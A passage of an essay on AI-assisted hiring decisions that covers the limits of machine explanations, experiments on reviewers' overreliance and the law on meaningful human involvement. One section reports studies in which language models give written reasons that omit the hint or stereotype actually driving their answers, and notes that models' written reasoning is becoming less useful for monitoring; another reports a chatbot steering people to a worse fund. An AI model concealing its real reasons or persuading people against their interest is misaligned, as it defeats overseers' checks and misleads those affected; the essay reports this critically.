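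This would take time. Suppose again that Herbert is right about 70% of applicants and the system about 90%, that their errors are independent, and that half of the applicants could do the job. The company would interview 97% of the suitable applicants, missing only the 3% whom both wrongly rejected (0.3 × 0.1). But it would also interview 37% of the unsuitable ones, because both would correctly reject only 63% (0.7 × 0.9). In all, it would interview about two-thirds of the applicants. That might be reasonable for an important management post with a dozen candidates, but not for a job with five hundred. If Herbert still turned April down after meeting her, he could tell her what he had learned in the interview that led him to reject her.

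## What machine explanations do in practice

An explanation can reveal a bias to Herbert only if it accurately describes the system, and it can improve his decision only if it helps him judge April's application. Researchers have tested both conditions, and neither holds in general.

A faithful explanation names what produced the system's output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the output, and an unsound one cites a factor that did not. In the paper's example, a language model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man who is highly intelligent and compassionate, and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is excellent at solving problems. The model favours the woman by 74% to 26%. If her sex or age affected that answer, an explanation that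 mentioned only her problem-solving would be incomplete, even if her problem-solving also counted. Incompleteness is the more serious fault for April, since an explanation could list her strengths and weaknesses correctly but leave out the bias.

### Fitting a simple model to a complicated one

Many tools produce an explanation after the system has given its output. LIME makes slightly altered copies of April's application, runs them through the system, and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Herbert reads this model.

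Suppose the system adds three points for each year of experience up to ten years and nothing after that, and April has nine years. The tool tries every whole number of years from 5 to 13 and fits a straight line to the scores, giving each the same weight. The line rises by two points a year. Herbert would conclude that three more years would have raised April's score from 74 to 80, enough to overtake the third-placed applicant on 79. In fact, one more year would have raised it to 77, and further years would have added nothing.

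If the tool had tried only values from 7 to 11 years, the line would have risen by 2.4 points a year, although the system doesn't add 2.4 points for any year. LIME reduces such errors by giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general objection to explaining a complicated model with a simple one. If the simple model matched the complicated one in every case, nobody would need the complicated one. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which. Rudin recommended using models that people can read instead. She pointed to a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about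 as well as COMPAS. This approach works best for data that fit in a table, and is less helpful to a company whose system reads CVs and covering letters as free text.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised a different worry about medical images in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A common kind of explanation colours the parts of a chest X-ray that most affected the system's output. The colours show which parts mattered, but not which feature of those parts the system responded to. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung will tend to assume that the system responded to the sign of pneumonia she would have looked for there, but it may have responded to how the hospital took the image. Ghassemi and colleagues preferred thorough testing to explanations of individual outputs.

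Both papers are old for the field, but newer software has not removed the basic difficulty. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) still describes such explanations as approximations that can be incomplete, imprecise or misleading.

### Why two methods can disagree

Two tools can explain the same output differently even when both are working correctly. Suppose a system deducts a total of 12 points from any application that shows a career break, an address outside the city, or both. One applicant's application shows both.

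One tool changes a single feature at a time. Removing the career break doesn't change the score, because the address still triggers the deduction. Moving the applicant into the city doesn't change it either, because the career break still triggers the deduction. The tool therefore gives both features a weight of zero. Another tool adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages their effects. The first one added lowers the score by 12 points and the second has no further effect, so each gets a weight of −6. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of dividing a joint payoff fairly among the people who produced it.

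The first tool correctly shows that neither feature made a difference by itself, and the second that together they lowered the score by 12 points. A recruiter who saw only the first explanation would think that career breaks and addresses didn't matter.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines the same problem from the side of the person who was turned down. When a request fails for several independent reasons, correcting one does not change the result. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still not give the person recourse, which is a way to get a different result. The applicant above might move house because a faithful explanation mentioned her address, and lose the 12 points again.

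Tools also differ in what they compare an applicant with. April's nine years of experience earned her 12 points relative to the average applicant, but could count against her relative to the shortlisted applicants, who might have more. Herbert would need to know which comparison the tool made before he could tell April whether her experience was a strength or a weakness.

### A language model's reasons for its own answer

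A language model can explain its recommendation in fluent prose, which looks more like what April asked for than a list of weights does. But the model produces the explanation like any other text, by generating words that are likely to follow the ones before. If Herbert asks for reasons after the recommendation, the model generates reasons that would plausibly follow it. Nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation reports what caused the recommendation. The shoppers did something similar when they explained their choice of stockings by a plausible theory.

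Models can also write out their reasoning before giving an answer. The model then generates the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But that text also includes April's whole application, so her college may influence the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early demonstration from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues asked models questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The models often gave the stereotyped answer and justified it with written reasoning that didn't mention the stereotyped feature.

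Later measurements found the same fault in models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint had evidently changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked models what change to the input would have altered their answer. The proposed changes usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest one too small to change the answer, so a rejected applicant who followed such advice would be rejected again.

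*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites a 2026 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that the factors in a model's written explanation are mostly insufficient to produce its output. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examines models that rank pieces of text and give reasons for the ranking. It uses the term "rationalization bias" for a tendency to give reasons that persuade people but cite features that didn't cause the ranking. The paper proposes a test that doesn't require trusting the reasons. Researchers change something that should be irrelevant, such as a label, while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the ranking or the reasons change.

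Some researchers read the evidence less pessimistically. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit such explanations, and that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, so a poor result could partly reflect the test. Still, an explanation could make a model more predictable overall but omit the one feature that mattered in April's case, and Herbert cannot tell from the text whether it did.

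### Answers without visible reasoning

Written reasoning is the best evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached that answer without writing the reasoning out. Similarly, a student who needs paper to do long division leaves a fairly reliable record of her method, while one who can do it in her head may write down tidier steps than the ones she used.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that help people oversee these models are weakening. One is the models' need to write down their reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that previously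 tested models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue. Models that predict text better before any further training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI concludes that the written reasoning of more intelligent models will be less useful for monitoring them.

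These results don't prove that any given rationale is false, because a model that can work without written reasoning may still use it. Mathematics problems also differ from job applications. But a recruiter takes a few minutes to rank an application, not 40, so it would be unwise to assume that a current model needs written reasons to rank one.

### What a written rationale did to 3,002 decisions

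Herbert's trust in a biased system is typical. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports a large experiment in which people screened CVs. They chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates without AI recommendations, but when they had recommendations they followed them closely, whichever group the system favoured and however strongly. Reviewers need something to make them check recommendations more carefully, and a written rationale might do that.

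Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested the effect of machine explanations in a real competition. MIT Solve, a programme that finds and funds social enterprises, had received 531 entries for its 2024 challenge on fairer access to health care. The researchers picked 48 at random and recruited 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should go through to the next stage. The evaluators made some decisions with no advice, some with a machine's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

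The team's earlier working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the set-up in more detail. Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each evaluator worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, with a timer counting down two and a half minutes for each entry. The advice came from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. It recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries.

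MIT Solve's staff regarded three of its five criteria as objective: whether the project had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and used technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The effect of the rationale depended on whether the advice was about an objective or a subjective criterion. The table gives the percentage of decisions that agreed with GPT-4. The evaluators in the first column had not seen its advice, so their agreement means they reached the same conclusion unaided.

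| What GPT-4 recommended | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Advice alone greatly increased agreement with GPT-4 for every type of recommendation. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or gave an objective ground for failure, but it raised agreement by a further 12 percentage points for subjective failures (p = 0.006). In those cases, unaided evaluators were least inclined to agree with GPT-4 and had the fewest facts to check. Experts were about as susceptible as everyone else. Overall, evaluators passed 68% of entries without advice, 62% with advice alone and 57% with a rationale. The 2025 paper reports a 19-percentage-point increase in agreement among people who had any AI advice.

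More agreement with GPT-4 would be welcome only if it had usually been right, so the quality of the decisions matters more. In all three versions of the paper, adding a rationale did not improve decisions beyond what advice alone achieved. The 2025 version reports that people made better decisions with either kind of advice than with none. The earlier version reports this benefit only for advice without a rationale, and so does the latest one, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

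The rationale also changed which mistakes people made. The 2025 paper says the rationale may have led evaluators to reject more high-potential entries. Wright reports a firmer finding from the latest version, that rationales led people to disproportionately follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives". A false negative here is an entry that the evaluator rejected but an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The evaluators also made fewer "productive overrides", in which someone spots a faulty recommendation and rightly departs from it. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, adds that four experts set the standard and that wrong approvals fell.

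A weak entry that is wrongly approved takes up some of a later reviewer's time, but that reviewer can still turn it down. A strong entry rejected at the first stage gets no second look, so the loss falls on its author, and April is in the same position.

The experiment has limits. Whether an entry deserved to advance on subjective grounds is a matter of opinion, so a rejection counted as "wrong" if four experts disagreed with it. Evaluators without advice said they gave entries the benefit of the doubt, but MIT Solve could not keep doing that because it wanted to screen out more than half. These evaluators could also open an AI-written summary of each entry, so they were not wholly unaided. Two and a half minutes is little time to check a rationale of perhaps 200 words against a long application, though it is twice what the benefits clerk has for a whole file.

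Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely people examined each entry. When GPT-4 failed an entry on objective grounds and gave a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. When it failed an entry on subjective grounds and gave no rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to agree. Nobody assigned people to click more or less, so closer attention may not have caused either result. The patterns do suggest that closer examination helps mainly when there are facts to check.

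### When checking is cheap

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), suspected that many experiments had found no benefit from explanations because reading them was as much work as doing the task. They ran five experiments in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where people could check a highlighted route much faster than they could find the exit themselves. They helped less when the maze was easy to solve without them or when the explanation was hard to follow. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more by being right.

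On this account, people decide whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose a reviewer thinks that the advice is wrong one time in ten, that a check would catch 80% of the errors, and that avoiding a bad decision is worth 30 minutes of their time. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes. A sensible reviewer will skip a check that takes ten minutes, but an explanation that shows where to look and cuts the check to one minute makes it worthwhile.

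But an explanation can also make the advice seem more reliable. If a persuasive rationale convinces the reviewer that the advice is wrong only one time in fifty, checking is worth about half a minute to the reviewer, who will skip even the one-minute check. The same explanation can therefore make checking quicker and make it seem unnecessary. The reviewer also decides that catching a mistake is worth 30 minutes. April would value catching a mistake about her application much more, but she doesn't decide whether to check.

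Matschak and colleagues found signs of both effects in an experiment with 200 people who classified prices with the help of AI. Some participants also saw which features had contributed most to each recommendation. The researchers measured how often people abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice. Greater transparency went directly with fewer of these mistakes, but it also went with more trust in the system's competence and a stronger tendency to place responsibility on the AI, both of which went with more mistakes. The researchers found no comparable effect on how often people used correct advice to fix their own errors. They did not assign trust or feelings of responsibility at random, so the causal chain is less certain than the two opposing tendencies. If they are right about the chain, an explanation meant to make Herbert more responsible could make him feel less responsible.

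*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the system and to lose when the system was better, which fits the earlier arithmetic about overriding a more accurate adviser. Explanations from the system made no significant difference to how well the combinations performed.

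Explanations could still matter despite that last result, since the average could also be zero if they helped in some experiments and did harm in others. Most of the experiments also predate written rationales from language models, so they provide little evidence about the kind of explanation Lane and colleagues tested.

### Experiments of 2026

Experiments with newer rationales have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw a system's predictions with explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and they did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People also took longer to decide, so taking longer does not prove that someone is checking the advice.

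*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People saw either the system's answer alone or the answer with one of three additions:

| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
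| Answer and probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The reported percentages imply that the system was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers would therefore have done better by copying all of them, while those who read the language model's explanations did better than the system. Designers of decision support hope for this result, but Vaccaro and colleagues' evidence suggests they seldom get it.

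The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check a claim in an explanation about what an argument assumes by rereading the argument. The question also has a correct answer, while a judgment about whether an entry's quality is "good enough" may not. Even so, people failed to recover from more than half of the wrong advice.

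An easy check doesn't help people who don't know it exists. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was certain to leave them with more money. One fund charged a lower commission on each payment, and the other charged a lower management fee at the end. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the first charges 2 euros per payment and 5% at the end, and the second charges 10 euros and 1%. Before any gains or losses, someone who pays in 100 euros keeps 98 × 0.95 = 93.10 in the first fund and 90 × 0.99 = 89.10 in the second. Someone who pays in 400 keeps more in the second fund, 386.10 compared with 378.10.

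A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by 23.6 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice made no detectable difference. Human advisers, who had no professional training and earned a commission, had smaller effects in both directions. The second fund's lower management fee is a true and relevant reason to choose it, but it doesn't settle which fund is better, which people could work out with one multiplication for each fund.

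Some kinds of help direct people to the evidence instead of arguing for an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) separates remedies that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from those that tell them more about the system, such as explanations and statements of confidence. In the studies of both kinds that *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews, sources and questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them reject a language model's wrong answers. But explanations and sources both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Measures that made people deliberate reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. The LSAT participants, by contrast, gave their best ratings to the explanations that helped them most. A company therefore can't choose a design by asking its recruiters which one they prefer. It would have to test whether the recruiters catch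 errors it already knows about.

### Catching an error or finding words for a decision

Whether an explanation has to be faithful depends on the error a person is trying to catch. Someone who reads that an LSAT answer contradicts the second sentence of a passage can check that sentence without knowing what actually led the model to its answer. Even an invented rationale can be useful if it directs people to the evidence they need to check.

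Catching discrimination is different, because a rationale can be true and still conceal it. Herbert would need either a faithful explanation or a test that changed April's college and postcode together and ran her application again. The test is safer, because he can't tell whether a rationale is faithful by reading it.

To catch either kind of error, people need to compare the rationale with something else, such as a file, a calculation or an opinion they wrote down beforehand. Several of Lane and colleagues' evaluators asked to form an opinion before they saw the advice. The comparison must also take much less time than redoing the whole task, and people must have that time and some reason to use it. In seventy-two seconds, the benefits clerk could check a date that an explanation cites, but not a claim that the medical evidence is weak.

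Without these conditions, a rationale mostly gives people something to say. Suppose that Herbert has no view of April's application and reads that it "does not convey leadership presence". No record could disprove this. He may even begin to see the application that way, much as many of the analysts in the farming trial later repeated the agent's arguments as their own. He could copy the phrase into his letter to April, which would finally give her a reason specific to her case. But if he had already accepted the recommendation before he read the phrase, it was not his reason for turning her down.

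## When the law treats a person as the one who decided

Herbert's name is on April's rejection letter whether he judged her application himself or only accepted the system's advice. In several legal systems, her rights against the company depend partly on which he did. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out when a person has made a decision rather than just signed off on a machine's.

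### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

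The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has limited how far organizations can avoid rules that depend on the word "solely" by having someone approve each output. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

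The CJEU held that producing the score could itself be a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's computers produced that probability automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender relies so heavily on a score that the score plays a "determining role", Article 22 applies to the score, whatever a bank employee does afterwards.

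The Court's main worry was a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, OQ could not have demanded information about the scoring from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given it to her because banks generally don't have it.

A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders use scores. The Court did not say how often lenders must follow a score before it plays a determining role. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is also ambiguous, since a careful loan officer who never saw the score might refuse most of the same people after reading their bank statements. Comparing applicants with similar finances but different scores would be more informative.

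### Uber's reviewers

A company that builds and runs its own system cannot attribute a decision to an outside supplier, but it can say that its staff decided. When drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts over suspected fraud, the company said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. A Dutch district court accepted in 2021 that this was enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the appeal court found that the reviews were only "a symbolic act". Uber had not shown, for example, what the reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge the cases.

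The ruling matters for anyone in April's position because she could hardly prove what Herbert did before he signed. If the company has to show that his review was real, it needs records of what he looked at and what he could judge.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for fully automated decisions about drivers, after a complaint that began with 171 drivers in France. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions. Hennis adds that the duty under Article 22 falls on the organisation that decides about the person, even if it bought the software. Herbert's company could ask its supplier for test results, but the supplier could not review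 April's application on its behalf.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

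These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026).

Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer is able to do. A system with a clear display and an override button could meet its requirements even if Herbert accepted every recommendation without thinking. The decision about April might then count as solely automated under the GDPR, although the software complied with the AI Act.

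### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced these articles and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister make regulations listing cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

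The same Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under this test, the decisions of the benefits clerk who approves four hundred unread files a day would not count as entirely automated, because the clerk could reject any of the files. Under the general test, the clerk's approvals would almost certainly not count as meaningful involvement.

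Britain has also changed its rules on solely automated decisions. The CJEU reads the EU's Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions, with exceptions, whereas British organisations may now make most of them if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity or health.

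Many employers seem not to realise that these rules apply to them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), says most of them thought they were using decision support. The employers had volunteered, so they may not be typical, though firms that expected criticism had little reason to take part.

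According to DLA Piper, the ICO tests whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. An example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is close to April's case. A hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers before accepting them, but uses the same software to reject another with a click because of a low automated score. The manager is meaningfully involved only in the first decision.

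Managers understandably work this way, since they may have to employ the people they select and will never meet the others. But rejected candidates then get the least attention. The ICO wants employers to keep human involvement consistent across all candidates at a given stage. Spending five minutes on each of 500 applicants would take almost 42 hours, so some employers will reasonably prefer to admit that the first stage is automated and provide the safeguards.

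In 2019 the ICO also advised that reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendation, but should weigh it up and consider other factors. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. The ICO's *Human review* recommends training, independence, a manageable caseload and a log of overrides with the reasons for them.

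This test does not depend on how opaque the method is. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) explains that automated decision-making need not involve AI or a complex algorithm. If Herbert rejected everyone who scored below 50 on a points table he could work out by hand, and considered nothing else, those rejections could also be solely automated.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended much broader reform. The summary of its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific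 adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

The committee's standard is not law. It would be hard to meet, because analysts in the farming trial often gave up even preferences they had already stated. If reviewers recorded a view before opening the recommendation, the organisation would at least have evidence that they had formed one.

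### Corroborating a machine in California

Regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency finalised in 2025 cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in hiring. Businesses using it must comply from January 2027. The rules do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This definition is clearer than the word "meaningful", and it requires the person to review the output, not just be able to.

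From 1 July 2027, the second law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, samples of work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Workers can't sue under the law, and penalties are at most $500 per violation.

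SmarterArticles compares this with Amazon's practice at a Baltimore warehouse, where about 300 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. An Amazon lawyer wrote in 2018 that the company's system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, while Amazon said that supervisors could override it. SB 947 requires somebody to look for evidence, so the ability to override the system would not be enough.

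How much it helps to look for supporting evidence depends on where the evidence comes from. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for two hours. A supervisor who checks the scanner log will find two idle hours, since the system used the same log. If the supervisor talks to the packer, he or she might learn that a conveyor belt had broken down. Searching for support also differs from asking whether the recommendation is right. Most long personnel files contain a late arrival or a lukewarm appraisal, so a reviewer who wants to corroborate a dismissal can usually find something.

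### A decision without a mental process

European and British rules on human involvement are meant to protect people from automated decisions. An Australian court also considered human involvement, but in a case where the taxpayer wanted a letter to count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an officer entered information into a computer template, which produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his tax debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it.

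The majority of the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly, but no officer had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the law could not keep assuming a human mental process when automated systems were making more and more decisions. He thought that letting officials disown what looked to everyone else like a decision would undermine good administration.

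The lack of human thought therefore protected OQ, because a machine had in effect decided about her, but deprived Mr Pintarich of the benefit of a letter, because nobody had made a decision. Australia's parliament can avoid the problem by statute. Its social security law, for example, treats the output of an approved computer program as the decision of the responsible official.

The test in *Pintarich* requires very little thought about the person affected. If it applied to private employers, Herbert would pass it, because he concluded that he would reject April and then did so. The benefits clerk is a harder case, because the clerk reached a conclusion about signing but perhaps not about stopping this man's benefit.

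### Did Herbert decide?

The tests differ most in how much independence they require and whether they mention time. A dash in the table means a test does not specifically address the point.

| Test | Knowledge | Independence | Authority to depart from the advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ruling | Company must show what reviewers know | Review must be more than symbolic | — | — |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Can stay aware of automation bias | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | — |
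| ICO guidance | Trained and competent | Weighs the output with other factors | Authority and discretion, with no penalty for using them | Manageable caseload |
| Joint Committee, with Crick's additions | Sufficiently informed | View not simply shaped by the output | Permission and practical power | Enough to act |
| California privacy agency | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Analyses other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | — |
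| SB 947 | Can recognise a misleading output | Finds supporting information | Uncorroborated output cannot be used | — |
| *Pintarich* | Reaches a conclusion | — | — | — |

In the original story, Herbert rejects April because the system recommends it. He has the authority to override the recommendation and probably understands what it means. But if he did not compare it with her file, he fails the ICO's test and the California agency's, and a court following the Uber ruling could well call his part symbolic. SB 947 would not help April, because it does not cover hiring.

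In the other version, Herbert reads the top ten applications and puts April among the best three, but then defers to the system because it has a better record than his. He seems to be meaningfully involved, even though the result is what the system recommended, because he has studied her application and could have insisted on his own view. SCHUFA makes this less certain, because if he defers every time, a court might find that the ranking plays the determining role and is itself the decision. However, the CJEU was considering an agency and a bank that could each send OQ to the other, and it is unclear how far its reasoning extends to a single company.

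How often reviewers agree with the system is a poor test of whether they made the decisions themselves. The conscientious reviewer in the earlier calculation disagreed with the system in 34% of cases but sensibly followed it every time, so a log would show no overrides. Hennis suggests that reviewers should depart from the advice often enough to prove that they can, but a reviewer who overrode it in 5% of cases just to satisfy an inspector would lower the accuracy of the decisions from 90% to about 87%, even if they chose only cases in which they disagreed. Data Protection Report describes a better standard, under which routine agreement counts against reviewers if they cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the output, which a record of their first impressions would show.

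Nothing in the table requires Herbert to explain why the system ranked April low. He must understand the system's limits and be able to interpret its output, but someone can do both even if its inner workings are opaque. He mainly has to judge the application. So under the law, as in the earlier conclusion, a person who can't explain the machine may still have made the decision.

Failing these tests does not excuse Herbert morally. A finding that the decision was solely automated places duties on the company, but it does not settle whether he should have read the file before using his authority to turn someone down. Legal liability for the harm is a separate question.

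Treating Herbert as the one who decided can also leave April with less protection. In Britain, she has the rights in Article 22C to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision only if his involvement was not meaningful. If he gave her file a few minutes, just enough to satisfy the test, she would lose those rights and might gain very little from his attention. A company that wanted to limit complaints would therefore have a reason to give each file only that much attention. It could avoid this problem by offering every rejected applicant a review, whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

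### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, doubts that people can provide the oversight that laws like these require. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that many assign people tasks they cannot reliably perform. He thought such policies can make matters worse, because having a human reviewer reassures the public about a system that nobody should be using and shifts blame away from the people who chose it.

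Later experiments support much of this. In a study by Lane and colleagues, evaluators followed GPT-4 more closely when it gave reasons that were hard to check. Article 14 is meant to encourage awareness of automation bias, but that awareness may not help much either. People who learned that a chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice were no less likely to choose the worse fund it recommended.

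One reply is that reviewers can do more than correct errors. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues on the roles of humans in the loop, which include justifying decisions and slowing a process down. A benefits officer who rarely catches a mistake might still explain a refusal kindly and tell the claimant how to appeal. This help is useful, but it does not answer Green's argument, because governments usually present human review as protection against bad decisions.

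A better reply is that the institution matters as well as the individual reviewer. Johann Laux, whose work Crick also discusses, argues that whether oversight is real or ceremonial depends on the institution, including the information and incentives it gives reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also examines how the way organisations set up oversight affects whether it works. The clerk could not properly review four hundred files a day but might manage forty, with twelve minutes for each.

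Tests of meaningful involvement can also accommodate Green's evidence. The policies he criticises are based on the assumption that adding a person makes a system safe. Under the British test, a regulator can instead conclude that the person made no real difference and treat the decision as automated. If people cannot oversee a certain kind of system, organisations must stop describing it as decision support.

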